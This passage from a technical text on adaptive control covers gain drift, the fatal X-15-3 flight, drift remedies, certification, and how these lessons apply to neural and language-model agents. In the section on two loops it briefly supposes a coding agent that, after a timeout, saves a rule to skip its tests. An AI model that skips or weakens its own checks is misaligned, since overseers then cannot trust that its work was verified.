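The update law multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the results over time. If the error and the signal contain the same sine wave, their product includes the square of that wave, which averages one half instead of zero, so the gain keeps growing as long as the wave persists. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop also feeds the wave back in step with itself, so the wave grows. In the last two runs, the output seemed to settle while the gain kept rising.

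Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence, because every real plant has unmodelled dynamics and disturbances. They accepted that restricting the commands would prevent the failure in the first run, but a designer cannot control the disturbances.

Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. There are two good objections to the first run. Its command contains only a constant and a fast wave, so the controller learns about the plant at only two frequencies, and the designer's model is badly wrong at one of them. The desired response to that wave is also less than a fifth of the wave's size, so a sensible operator would not command it. Neither objection applies to the runs with tiny disturbances, and researchers responded to those by changing the algorithms. Nguyen writes in *Adaptive Control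 for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that two of the standard modifications can stabilise this plant, although designers have to choose their settings ad hoc.

### A gain that rises while the error falls

The last run in the table has a close parallel in the simple controller from the previous section, which raises its gain as long as there is any deviation. Let $a=1$, add a constant disturbance of 0.1, and let the controller's corrections arrive 0.05 time units late:

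$$x'(t)=x(t)-k(t)\,x(t-0.05)+0.1,\qquad k'=x^2$$

Once the gain is well above 1, the deviation stays close to the value at which the correction balances the disturbance, which is $x\approx 0.1/(k-1)$. Substituting this into the rule for the gain gives

$$k'\approx\frac{0.01}{(k-1)^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad (k-1)^3\approx 0.03\,t$$

The gain therefore rises roughly as the cube root of $0.03t$, and the deviation falls at a matching rate.

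To find where the loop becomes unstable, hold the gain fixed and look for an oscillation at frequency $\omega$ that neither grows nor shrinks. It has to satisfy $k\cos(0.05\,\omega)=1$ and $k\sin(0.05\,\omega)=\omega$. The lowest gain that does so is 30.8, which the controller reaches after about 880,000 time units. The same calculation with other delays gives the *time-delay margin*, the largest extra delay that the loop can take before it becomes unstable:

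| Time | Gain | Deviation | Time-delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.032 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.015 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 15.4 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 880,000 | 30.8 | 0.003 | 0 |

An evaluator who recorded only the deviation would see a new best score at every check until the failure. Once the gain passes 30.8, even tiny disturbances start a growing oscillation, which raises the gain and so makes the oscillation grow faster. The collapse takes at most a few thousand time units, after nearly 900,000 of improvement.

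The approximation assumes that the deviation settles much faster than the gain changes. This is true for most of the run, but not close to the limit, where oscillations die out slowly. The limit of 30.8 is exact only for a fixed gain. In practice the gain slightly exceeds it before the oscillation becomes visible, but the error is small because the gain is then rising by only about 0.00001 per time unit.

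The time of failure is much less certain because it depends on quantities a designer may not know. Doubling the disturbance would bring the failure forward to about 220,000 time units, and halving the delay would postpone it to about 7.6 million. Without a disturbance, the gain would stop rising and the loop would never fail.

In an example from Nguyen, the disturbance varies but stays bounded. The deviation shrinks towards zero and the command stays bounded, but the gain grows without limit, reaching nearly 190 after 5,000 time units.

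### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a strong effect minutes later, during the descent. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive system, the MH-96, made by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

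According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Its designers used oscillation within a certain range of frequencies as a sign that the gain was high enough.

Pilots rated the system about the same as the fixed gains in most phases of flight and better during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. But its gain was often far from the intended value. Electrical noise or turbulence could push the gain too low. Large or rapid commands could saturate the system's electronics and hide the oscillation signal, which made the gain rise too high. Pitch and roll shared the same control surfaces, so on two flights corrections in pitch used up all the available movement and the pilot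 briefly lost control in roll.

On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 carried an experimental probe on its wingtip. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet. |
| 10:31:07 | The probe's motor starts to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. |
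| 10:31:40 | The pilot, Major Michael Adams, begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre. He exceeds the planned angles, and the nose starts to drift to the right. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small rocket thrusters. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. |
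| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

The accident killed Adams, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The final oscillation was a *limit cycle*, meaning it sustained itself at a constant size. Barshi and colleagues conclude that it produced the forces that broke the aircraft. NASA's 1971 report gives more weight to the loss of damping, which allowed the motions left over from the spin to continue. Both accounts treat the MH-96 as part of the cause, but its contribution came last in a long sequence of events.

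The arcing started the sequence. According to NASA (2015), the probe had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, and engineers assumed without rigorous analysis that it would be safe higher up. Ground controllers had several signs of malfunction but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the controllers could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission.

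Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. He also appears to have forgotten to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle. The accident board suspected that he had become disoriented. It recommended screening pilots for vertigo and giving ground controllers a heading display, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

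In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96. To represent the electrical fault, they cut the effect of the right-hand control surface by 80% after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading by about 15 degrees, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

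Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault. Its design accounted for limits on the movement of the control surfaces, and its update law restrained the adaptive parameters if they grew too large. They conclude that modern controllers would have flown all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safely.

One simulated fault can't support such a broad claim. The researchers had no flight recordings from the crash, so the 80% was an assumption. They also designed the new controller for this type of fault and prepared it for ten points along the planned flight path, not the aircraft's whole range of conditions. In Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the electrical disturbance ended before Adams reported the spin, whereas the simulated loss of control was permanent. The simulation does show that such a fault could have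 led to much of what happened, and that a controller designed for the fault can cope with it.

### Remedies for drift

Engineers have several ways to stop a gain from drifting, and the example with the constant disturbance shows what each one costs:

| Remedy | Rule for the gain | Final gain | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $k'=x^2$ | Unstable above 30.8 | Grows |
| Dead zone | No change while the deviation is below 0.01 | 11 | 0.010 |
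| Leakage | $k'=x^2-0.001k$ | 2.9 | 0.054 |
| Projection | $k'=x^2$, but the gain stops at 20 | 20 | 0.005 |
| Normalisation | $k'=x^2/(1+x^2)$ | Unstable above 30.8 | Grows |

A *dead zone* stops learning when the error is small enough that the disturbance alone could have caused it. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbance is. If the disturbance were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the gain would have to reach 41 before the deviation fell below 0.01, and the loop would become unstable before then.

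*Leakage*, also called σ modification, steadily pulls the gain back towards zero, so the controller gradually loses what it has learned. Even when there is no disturbance, the gain falls until it is barely large enough to stabilize the plant, and the deviation settles at about 0.03 instead of zero. A variant called e modification makes the leak proportional to the error, so the leakage stops when the error is zero.

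*Projection* keeps the gain within preset limits. Here the upper limit must be high enough to control the plant but below 30.8, so the designer needs to know something about both $a$ and the delay. Normalisation fixes the MIT rule but not this drift, because dividing by $1+x^2$ makes almost no difference when $x$ is small.

Added excitation prevents bursting in the house, but it would do harm here because every deviation raises the gain. If deliberate variations kept the average of $x^2$ at 0.001, the gain would reach its limit after about 30,000 time units.

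Nguyen concludes that such modifications greatly reduce the problems of drift and delay but can't eliminate them if the designer doesn't fully know the nature of the uncertainty. The modifications also remove the guarantee that the error will go to zero. An evaluator who compared controllers only on their final error would therefore prefer the unmodified one, as long as the test ended before that controller failed.

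### Margins, faults and flight trials

To measure a time-delay margin, an engineer adds an artificial delay to the loop and lengthens it until the loop becomes unstable. Nguyen shows that the margin of standard model reference adaptive control shrinks to zero as the speed of adaptation increases without limit. In one of his simulations, a delay of 0.002 seconds made the standard controller unstable. A modified controller had a calculated margin of 0.28 seconds, and it began to diverge when he added a delay of that length. The modification that increased the margin also made the output settle at 1.5 instead of 1.

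An adaptive controller's margin depends on what it has learned. In the drift example, the margin falls from 0.28 after 1,000 time units to 0.05 after 100,000. A test at release would not detect this drop, so the engineer should repeat the test on copies of the controller saved at different ages.

The size of the command also affects how an adaptive controller behaves. Nguyen doubled a command from 1 to 2, which would double the response of a linear controller. With σ modification, the output rose only from 1.28 to 2.18. With e modification, it nearly doubled, but the size and frequency of the oscillations changed. As with the MIT rule, a test at one command size is therefore weak evidence of how the controller will behave at another.

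*Fault injection* means deliberately breaking or changing part of the system during a test, as Dydek and colleagues did in their simulation. NASA's engineers did something similar on the ground in the 1960s when they connected the MH-96 to a simulator with a full-size copy of the X-15's controls. They found problems that computer studies and flights in another aircraft had not revealed, including much more slack in the X-15's mechanical linkages.

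They also changed the simulated aerodynamics until nobody could have flown the aircraft unaided, and the MH-96 still made it acceptable to fly. But NASA's 1971 report describes this result as typical when the system's gain was near its intended value, and in real flight the gain was not near that value most of the time. A fault-injection test therefore needs to start from the internal states that the controller reaches in use.

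Simulations can also miss a limit cycle that appears only after an unusual combination of events. Engineers can look for one directly with *describing function analysis*, which treats the oscillation as a single sine wave and calculates the sizes and frequencies at which the loop would sustain it. In NASA's 2015 account of the accident, engineers used this older technique to explain the X-15's limit cycle. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found it.

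The same account describes flight trials of an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, NASA's heavy rocket. This controller strengthens the response of an ordinary fixed-gain controller when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and weakens that response when it detects unwanted oscillation. In 2013, before the rocket had flown, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet whose own controls made it respond like the rocket. The jet flew more than 100 trajectories, some under simulated extreme conditions. The flights exposed the software to real sensors and real air, but the jet could only imitate the rocket's behaviour as engineers then understood it.

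### L1 adaptive control

*L1 adaptive control* is a more recent attempt to combine fast learning with a safe margin. It estimates the unknown parameters very quickly but passes the command through a filter that removes fast changes. Its supporters claim that this lets designers speed up learning without reducing robustness.

Critics reply that the filter makes the learning unnecessary. Their argument is easy to follow for the plant $x'=ax+u$. Suppose the desired behaviour is $x'=-x$, so that the controller has to cancel $\theta x$, where $\theta=a+1$ is unknown. It uses an estimate $\hat\theta$ both to predict the deviation, as $\hat x$, and to compute a filtered command:

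$$\hat x'=-\hat x+u+\hat\theta x,\qquad u'=-c\,(u+\hat\theta x)$$

The first equation shows that $u+\hat\theta x$ equals $\hat x'+\hat x$. Substituting this into the second and integrating gives, apart from a constant,

$$u=-c\,\hat x-c\int\hat x\,dt$$

The estimate $\hat\theta$ no longer appears, which leaves a *PI controller*, a standard fixed controller that responds to the error and its running total. This one uses the predicted deviation instead of the measured one, but fast learning keeps the two nearly equal. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) proves that the equivalence to a PI controller holds whatever rule updates the estimates. *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) proves a related result for standard model reference controllers with a filter at the plant's input.

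A fixed PI controller can be a good choice. In the drift example, one with $c=4$ would bring the deviation to zero despite the constant disturbance, and its time-delay margin would stay at about 0.22. But it works only if $a$ is below 4, so the designer has to know something about the plant in advance.

*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) defends L1 control. It points out that standard model reference control also behaves like a PI controller when it learns very fast, and that some L1 designs, such as those for plants with an unknown input gain, remain nonlinear and so are not equivalent to a PI controller. It also objects to a comparison in which a conventional adaptive controller outperformed an L1 controller. The conventional controller had a learning gain of 30, against 10,000 for the L1 controller, which suggests that the task did not need fast learning.

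The defence does not overturn the critics' central result for the designs that result covers. The defence also suggests a useful way to test any adaptive controller, by comparing it with a well-tuned fixed one on plants that change enough to make learning worthwhile.

### Certification

Engineers usually approve a fixed flight controller by calculating its stability margins at many speeds and altitudes. For an adaptive controller, they would also have to cover every set of gains it might learn and the path it took to reach them. Nguyen notes that the time-delay margin has no analytical formula under σ or e modification. His own modification allows a formula in the limit of very fast learning. But for plants that the uncertainty could make unstable, its guarantee requires a known bound on the unknown parameters. If that bound is wrong, the calculated margin may be wrong too.

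The Space Launch System's designers reduced this problem by limiting what the controller could adapt. They kept the algorithm simple and tied it directly to the stability margins that engineers use for fixed controllers. This makes the controller easier to check, but it can't adapt as freely as one that adjusts many parameters.

Adaptation can also hide faults that an inspector needs to know about. The MH-96 had two channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. Ten electronic faults occurred over its 65 flights, and the pilots noticed only one. The compensation kept the aircraft flyable but left less reserve for the next fault, so a certifier would need separate monitoring of the gains and the components.

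A good flight record is not enough either. X-15-3 completed 64 flights with the MH-96 before the accident. Even if every flight had carried the same independent risk, at 95% confidence 64 successes would rule out only loss rates above about 4.6% per flight. The risk was not the same on every flight, because the 65th was the first on which the probe operated at high altitude.

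## Which results of adaptive control carry over to neural agents

The adaptive controllers in the last two sections adjust a handful of numbers, while a neural network can have billions. The argument for applying the same theory to neural agents is that an agent and its environment form one *dynamical system*, meaning that their joint state at one moment determines their state at the next, apart from chance. Learning adds a second feedback loop, usually slower than the one between agent and environment. On this view, bursting, drift and sudden instability come from the interaction of the two loops, not from the linear equations in the standard examples. If so, the tests engineers devised for these failures also apply to neural agents.

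### One system with two loops

The first step holds for language-model agents as well as robots. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent's run as a closed loop whose state is the text the model can currently read and any persistent memory. The paper treats the *harness*, the software that assembles this text and carries out the model's actions, as the controller. It argues that reliability on long tasks depends on the harness, not the model.

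In the plant $x'=ax-kx$, stability depends on $a-k$, so neither the plant parameter $a$ nor the feedback gain $k$ determines stability alone. Similarly, a good harness can't rescue a model that ignores error messages. This implies that a test score measures the model and harness together.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) sorts agents that control physical processes into five levels by what they can change while running. An agent at the first level can change nothing. Each higher level lets it change something more, starting with its parameters and memory, then its choice among prepared strategies and tools, then the way it connects those tools, and finally its own goals. Engineers have standard stability conditions for several of these changes in isolation. For example, parameters must change slowly enough, and switches between strategies must be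 far enough apart. Eslami and Yu argue that an agent can meet each condition separately and still be unstable, because the changes interact with one another and with delays.

The second step, that learning is usually slower than acting, is less certain. It fits an agent whose weights change a little after each action. But an agent that learns from its current conversation learns as fast as it acts, and one stored note can change its behaviour abruptly. If a coding agent's tests time out once and it saves a rule to skip them, every later session starts from that rule. This is more like switching to another controller than like a drifting gain.

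Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller would stabilize it alone. Suppose a plant has two deviations, $x$ and $y$. Controller A makes the next $x$ equal to $2y$ and the next $y$ zero, while controller B makes the next $x$ zero and the next $y$ equal to $2x$. Either controller, used alone, removes every deviation within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with B, then $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,2)$, then $(4,0)$, then $(0,8)$. Testing each controller separately would not reveal this instability.

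### Old failures in a nonlinear plant

Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, provide evidence for the third step. They analyse the learner and the plant together. The controller's settings determine which states the plant visits, and those states determine how the settings change. At equilibrium, the average update is zero on the data the controller produces, much as it is for the performatively stable models described earlier.

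The plant and controller provably converge to such an equilibrium if four conditions hold. Each fixed controller must lead to a single long-run distribution of states, learning must be slow enough, and the system must start close enough to the equilibrium. The equilibrium must also satisfy a mathematical condition that accounts for how the controller changes the data it learns from.

In their main experiments, the plant's next deviation is $0.8x+0.15x^3$ plus noise, and a compensator has to learn to cancel the cubic term. The compensator is a weighted sum of $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies an error in the weights by

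$$1-\delta\lambda$$

where $\delta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the plant's states excite that particular combination of weights.

For the least excited combination, $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to the sixth power of the noise level. With a learning rate of 0.1, the slowest error takes about 2,300 steps to shrink to 37% of its size at a noise level of 0.18, and about 78,000 steps at 0.10. After 40,000 steps in the quieter plant, the compensator was accurate near zero but badly wrong beyond ±0.5, where the plant rarely went. This is the lack of persistent excitation described earlier, in a nonlinear plant.

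Learning faster can't fully solve this problem. For the constant term, $\lambda$ is about 1, so errors grow if the learning rate exceeds about 2. Between 2 and 2.19, the weights oscillated while the plant's state stayed within about 0.08 of zero, which is comparable to its ordinary noise. Above 2.19, the state swung across the full permitted range, from −2 to 2. An evaluator who recorded only the plant's state would have missed the oscillation in the weights and had no warning before the state became unstable.

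Another experiment shows how successful training can make a plant unstable. During training, a strong backup controller reduced the linear part of the plant's response from $1.05x$ to $0.25x$. The learning target was still $0.8x$, so an ideally trained compensator would add $0.55x$. Switching to a weaker backup controller left $0.8x$, so with the compensator's extra $0.55x$ the deviation would grow by 35% per step. Training in the simulation was incomplete, so deviations near zero grew by only 26% per step, but this still pushed the plant into two clusters near ±1.42. When learning resumed, the wide swings supplied varied data and the compensator recovered. Training with the weaker backup controller from the start avoided the problem.

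Estimating the speed of learning from a frozen controller's data can also give the wrong answer. When the compensator lacked the cubic term, a calculation that held the distribution of states fixed predicted that one error would shrink at a rate of 0.150. The true rate was 0.365, because each change in the weights also changed the states the plant visited.

These experiments show that the failures don't require a linear plant, but the compensator was still linear in its weights. Galatolo and Lippi verify their conditions only for such compensators, and their proof averages updates over all possible states rather than a finite sample. Many reinforcement-learning methods also train a *critic*, which estimates future reward partly from its own estimates for later states. Vernade and colleagues note that this training can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that widely used algorithms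 have no guarantee against it.

### What language-model agents lack

Model reference adaptive control assumes that some setting of the controller would make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. Vernade and colleagues compare this to *realizability* in machine learning, the assumption that the available policies include an optimal one. An engineer can check the assumption for a robot joint by writing down the joint's equations, but nobody has such equations for an agent that handles insurance claims.

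A joint also has sensors that report at every step how far off its angle is, and in which direction. A language-model agent may learn only at the end of a task that it has failed, without learning which way to change. The proofs depend on knowing that direction, as the adaptive controller with reversed wiring showed. A coding agent gets more frequent feedback from automated tests, but these usually check only part of what the user wants.

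Finally, a joint has one correct path to follow, while many replies to a question can be equally good. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines stability to mean that expected progress towards a goal never decreases. A measure of progress would then serve as a Lyapunov function, but a suitable one is hard to find. A coding agent that restructures a badly designed program may break most of the program's tests before fixing them, so measuring progress by the number of passing tests would make good work look unstable.

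Goals can also change during a task. Eslami and Yu's framework can represent such changes because it includes the goal in the system's state. But they set the ambiguity of language to zero and leave it for future work, so their analysis omits one of the main difficulties of controlling anything through a language model.

### An adaptive loop inside a learned policy

One response is to use adaptive control only for the part of a system that meets its assumptions. Annaswamy and colleagues train an outer policy by reinforcement learning on a simulated reference system. An adaptive inner loop then makes the real system behave like the simulated one. For a class of plants with matched uncertainty and fully measured states, they prove that the combination is stable from any starting point. The outer policy must stabilise the reference system, so the proof doesn't cover an arbitrary neural network.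 They tested the design on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform.

Vernade and colleagues tried a similar combination on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with six joints. A neural policy learned to run in about 200,000 steps, and the researchers froze it after a million. They then deployed it and, 200,000 steps later, halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might. The frozen policy's performance fell sharply. It helped only slightly to have the policy choose joint angles and a fixed controller carry them out. When the researchers let this controller adapt, the robot ran well again.

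The adaptive controller relied on several decisions by its designers. They knew that only the damping would change, so they let the controller adjust only the gain that compensates for damping. They limited that gain to between −0.3 and 0.3 and used a very small learning rate to prevent instability. Because a linear reference model can't reproduce how the robot's feet hit the ground, they replaced the usual tracking error with the error in predicting the next step, and so lost the theoretical guarantees.

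The example shows that adapting can be much better than staying fixed. It does not compare the hybrid with a neural policy that continued to learn, an alternative that Vernade and colleagues mention. The result also depends on the old way of running still being suitable, which it would not be if the robot lost a leg.

### Regret instead of a reference model

Regret-based control compares a controller's total loss with that of the best controller in some set, so it doesn't need a single correct path. In *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019), an early example, the algorithm first explores an unknown linear plant to estimate its equations, then minimises regret on the estimated plant. The proof requires the estimate to be close enough to the real plant that a controller that stabilises one also stabilises the other.

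*Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ against the best steady state that a stabilising controller could maintain. The plant is linear and known, the adversary fixes all the costs in advance, and the controller sees the full cost function after each step. To prevent switching from destabilising the plant, the algorithm keeps each controller long enough for any deviation from its target to at least halve. If a controller can amplify a deviation tenfold before shrinking it by 10% per step, this takes 29 steps.

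Low regret can itself guarantee stability. Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues proved in *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) that for linear plants with linear feedback, even regret that grows in proportion to $T$ is enough. This is because if a deviation grows by 10% per step, its quadratic cost grows by 21% per step and eventually exceeds any bound proportional to $T$.

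This link disappears if the score discounts the future, as reinforcement learning often does. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the discounted sum of squared deviations in the same example is about 31 times the initial squared deviation, even though the deviation itself grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Karapetyan and colleagues give a more general example in which the controller that minimises the discounted cost leaves the plant unstable.

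Their theorem also requires feedback gains that don't depend on the plant's history, which excludes most learning agents. It isn't useful for an agent that scores between 0 and 1 on each task, because the agent's regret can't exceed $T$ whatever it does.

Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics*, tested a regret-based method on small drones. The pursuing drone knew its own dynamics but had to learn how its target moved. It trained several predictors during the flight and chose among them by their recent accuracy. In simulation, when the target followed a star-shaped path or a random walk, the method's average tracking error was about 40% lower than that of a method using online neural networks. With real drones, the regret-based method had the lowest average error in all three experiments, including two in which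 the target switched behaviour. The other methods could do well on one type of motion but got worse when the motion changed.

In one simulation, the target fled faster when the pursuer came closer. The new method's errors were still at least 20% lower than those of the other methods. This probably understates its advantage, because a better pursuer faced a faster target.

The theoretical guarantee weakens as the target switches more often. If the best predictor changes $\kappa$ times in $T$ steps, the bound on average regret contains a term of order $(\kappa/T)^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, this term is 0.1 with one change every 10,000 steps and about 0.32 with one every 100.

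*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and covers plants whose dynamics a neural network can represent. Its bound on policy regret is of order $\sqrt{dNp}$ for $N$ steps, $d$ control inputs and $p$ network parameters. With six inputs and a million parameters, the bound on average regret per step falls to 0.1 after 600 million steps, again ignoring constants, which takes 69 days at 100 steps per second. With a billion parameters, it would take about 190 years. An agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but we would need some reason other than the bound to trust it.

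### Safety and forgetting when a robot changes

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied changes too large to handle with a small adjustment of gains. In one test, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while they removed and restored its legs every million steps. In another, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a coffee mug.

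They compared eight algorithms, using five random seeds for each. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard method that ignores safety. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits the expected safety cost, and CPPO-PID borrows a controller from control engineering to adjust the penalty for violations. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. Safe EWC, one of the researchers' own methods, also subtracts the safety cost from the reward. Forgetting is the loss of reward when a task returns, relative to the improvement during learning:

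| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

No method combined high performance, safety and good retention on both robots. Safe EWC came closest on the cheetah, but it completed only 14% of the arm tasks. Its low forgetting score on the arm (0.07) is weak evidence of retention, because it had learned little that it could forget. The arm's safety costs varied too much between runs and tasks for small differences between methods to be meaningful.

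Safety violations tended to rise when the task changed, even though the safety rule stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first switched to the button task, and again when that task returned. An average over the whole run would partly hide these peaks. The test was easier than many real deployments, because the algorithms knew when the task had changed and could violate the safety limits without ending the run.

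Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the safety penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. This failed, and the results they report are identical to those with no penalty, including the standard deviations. They suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a more likely explanation is that the penalty for past actions doesn't depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

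Adaptive control offers little help with forgetting. Coursey and colleagues note that even adaptive methods that need no model of the plant usually have to relearn conditions they have met before. An evaluator who used only tests from adaptive control could therefore miss forgetting, one of the main weaknesses of neural agents.

### Tests that need no proof

Several questions from adaptive control remain useful without its guarantees, because an evaluator can answer them by experiment on copies of the agent:

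| Question | Neural controller for a machine | Language-model agent with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation: does the test use everything the agent has learned? | Push it into states that it rarely visits | Set tasks that depend on each stored note |
| Delay: how late can feedback arrive? | Delay the sensor readings until the loop oscillates | Hold back tool results or user ratings for longer and longer |
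| Drift: what changes while the score stays level? | Compare the weights and responses of saved versions | Compare the stored notes and the answers to fixed questions |
| Time scales: do the effects of one update appear before the next? | Vary the learning rate | Vary the number of tasks between memory updates |

Experiments on language-model agents give weaker evidence than an engineer's calculations. For a fixed controller on a known plant, an engineer can calculate the time-delay margin from the equations and then check it by experiment. For a language-model agent, the margin can only be measured by experiment, and the result may not hold for other tasks. There is also no accepted equivalent of a Lyapunov function that would extend the result to untested starting points.

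### Stability or performance first

Vernade and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two fields to the systems each worked on. Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly used simulators, where an agent can fail millions of times without breaking anything. They came to judge methods by benchmark scores and to prefer general methods that improve with more computing power. Control engineers worked on physical plants, so they put stability before optimal performance and expected proofs. They can point to many designs that are optimal for the model but become unstable when the real plant differs slightly from it.

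Learning researchers reply that the proofs exclude the hard cases. Coursey and colleagues object that traditional adaptive control needs a known model structure and often assumes that unknown changes enter the model linearly, but many real systems fit neither assumption. The Half-Cheetah hybrid supports this objection, since its designers had to give up their guarantees to make it work on a robot whose feet touch the ground.

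This is a strong objection to relying on the guarantees, but not to using the tests, since an evaluator can delay an agent's feedback without knowing its equations. The control engineers' priorities are also easier to defend for a physical robot, which can't fall over a million times while it learns. But stability is not enough. An arm that never moved would never have knocked over the mug, and the method with the lowest safety cost in the arm experiment completed 1% of its tasks.

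## Evaluating the course of learning

Some of the robots that Coursey and colleagues trained did worse when a task returned than when they had last practised it. A single test at the end of training would have missed this. Evaluating an agent that keeps learning has to involve testing it at several points and describing how its abilities change, including its ability to learn what comes next.

### Gaines's grades

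Gaines provides terms for this in his 1969 article. He divides a controller's work into *tasks*, stretches of activity after which an observer can say whether the controller did well enough. With the heat pump, a task might be to reduce a shortfall of 8 degrees to below 2 degrees in three steps. When somebody wires the pump backwards, the learning thermostat fails its first attempt, ending the third step with a shortfall of 3 degrees. By then it has reversed its gain, so it passes every later attempt. Gaines calls an interaction *acceptable* if the controller, given the same task repeatedly, eventually succeeds and keeps succeeding.

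His other terms describe the condition of the controller:

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to a task | It succeeds at once and on every repetition | The fixed thermostat on a normal pump |
| Potentially adaptive to a set of tasks | From its present state, it could adapt to any one of them | A shoe that moulds itself to a foot |
| Compatibly adaptive | It stays potentially adaptive to all of them, whatever sequence it meets | The learning thermostat on normal and reversed pumps |
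| Jointly adaptive | In adapting to any one task, it becomes adapted to all of them and stays so | The learning thermostat on two normally wired pumps, one slightly weaker |

In symbols, let $\sigma(s,u)$ be the state of a controller that starts in state $s$ and performs the sequence of tasks $u$, and let $A(t)$ be the set of states in which it is adapted to task $t$. For a set of tasks $T$, the potentially adaptive states $P(T)$ and the compatibly adaptive states $C(T)$ are

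$$P(T)=\{s:\ \text{for every } t\in T,\ \sigma(s,t^N)\in A(t)\ \text{for some } N\}$$

$$C(T)=\{s:\ \sigma(s,u)\in P(T)\ \text{for every sequence } u \text{ of tasks from } T\}$$

where $t^N$ means $N$ repetitions of $t$.

The controller whose gain only rises can be potentially adaptive without being compatibly adaptive. Suppose one plant has $a=40$, while another has $a=1$ but receives its corrections 0.05 time units late, a delay that makes it unstable at gains above 30.8. Starting from a gain of zero, the controller can adapt to either plant. But adapting to the plant with $a=40$ leaves the gain at 80 or more, and the controller can then never stabilise the delayed plant. An evaluator who reset the controller before each test would not discover this failure.

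Testing tasks in pairs isn't enough either. Gaines notes that a controller may handle tasks 1 and 2 together, and tasks 2 and 3 together, yet lose its ability to adapt when given tasks 1 and 3. A controller that performs every task well without learning also counts as compatibly adaptive. To show that a system learns, an evaluator needs tasks that no single fixed setting can satisfy, such as the two ways of wiring the pump.

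### Forgetting, transfer and plasticity

Gaines's grades are pass or fail, whereas current research mostly uses scores. Let $a_{i,j}$ be an agent's score on task $j$ after it has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines average performance and forgetting over $T$ tasks as

$$\text{AP}=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{T,j},\qquad \text{forgetting}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ \max_{j\le k\le T-1}\big(a_{k,j}-a_{T,j}\big)$$

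*Backward transfer* is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, and *forward transfer* is the effect of earlier training on tasks still to come:

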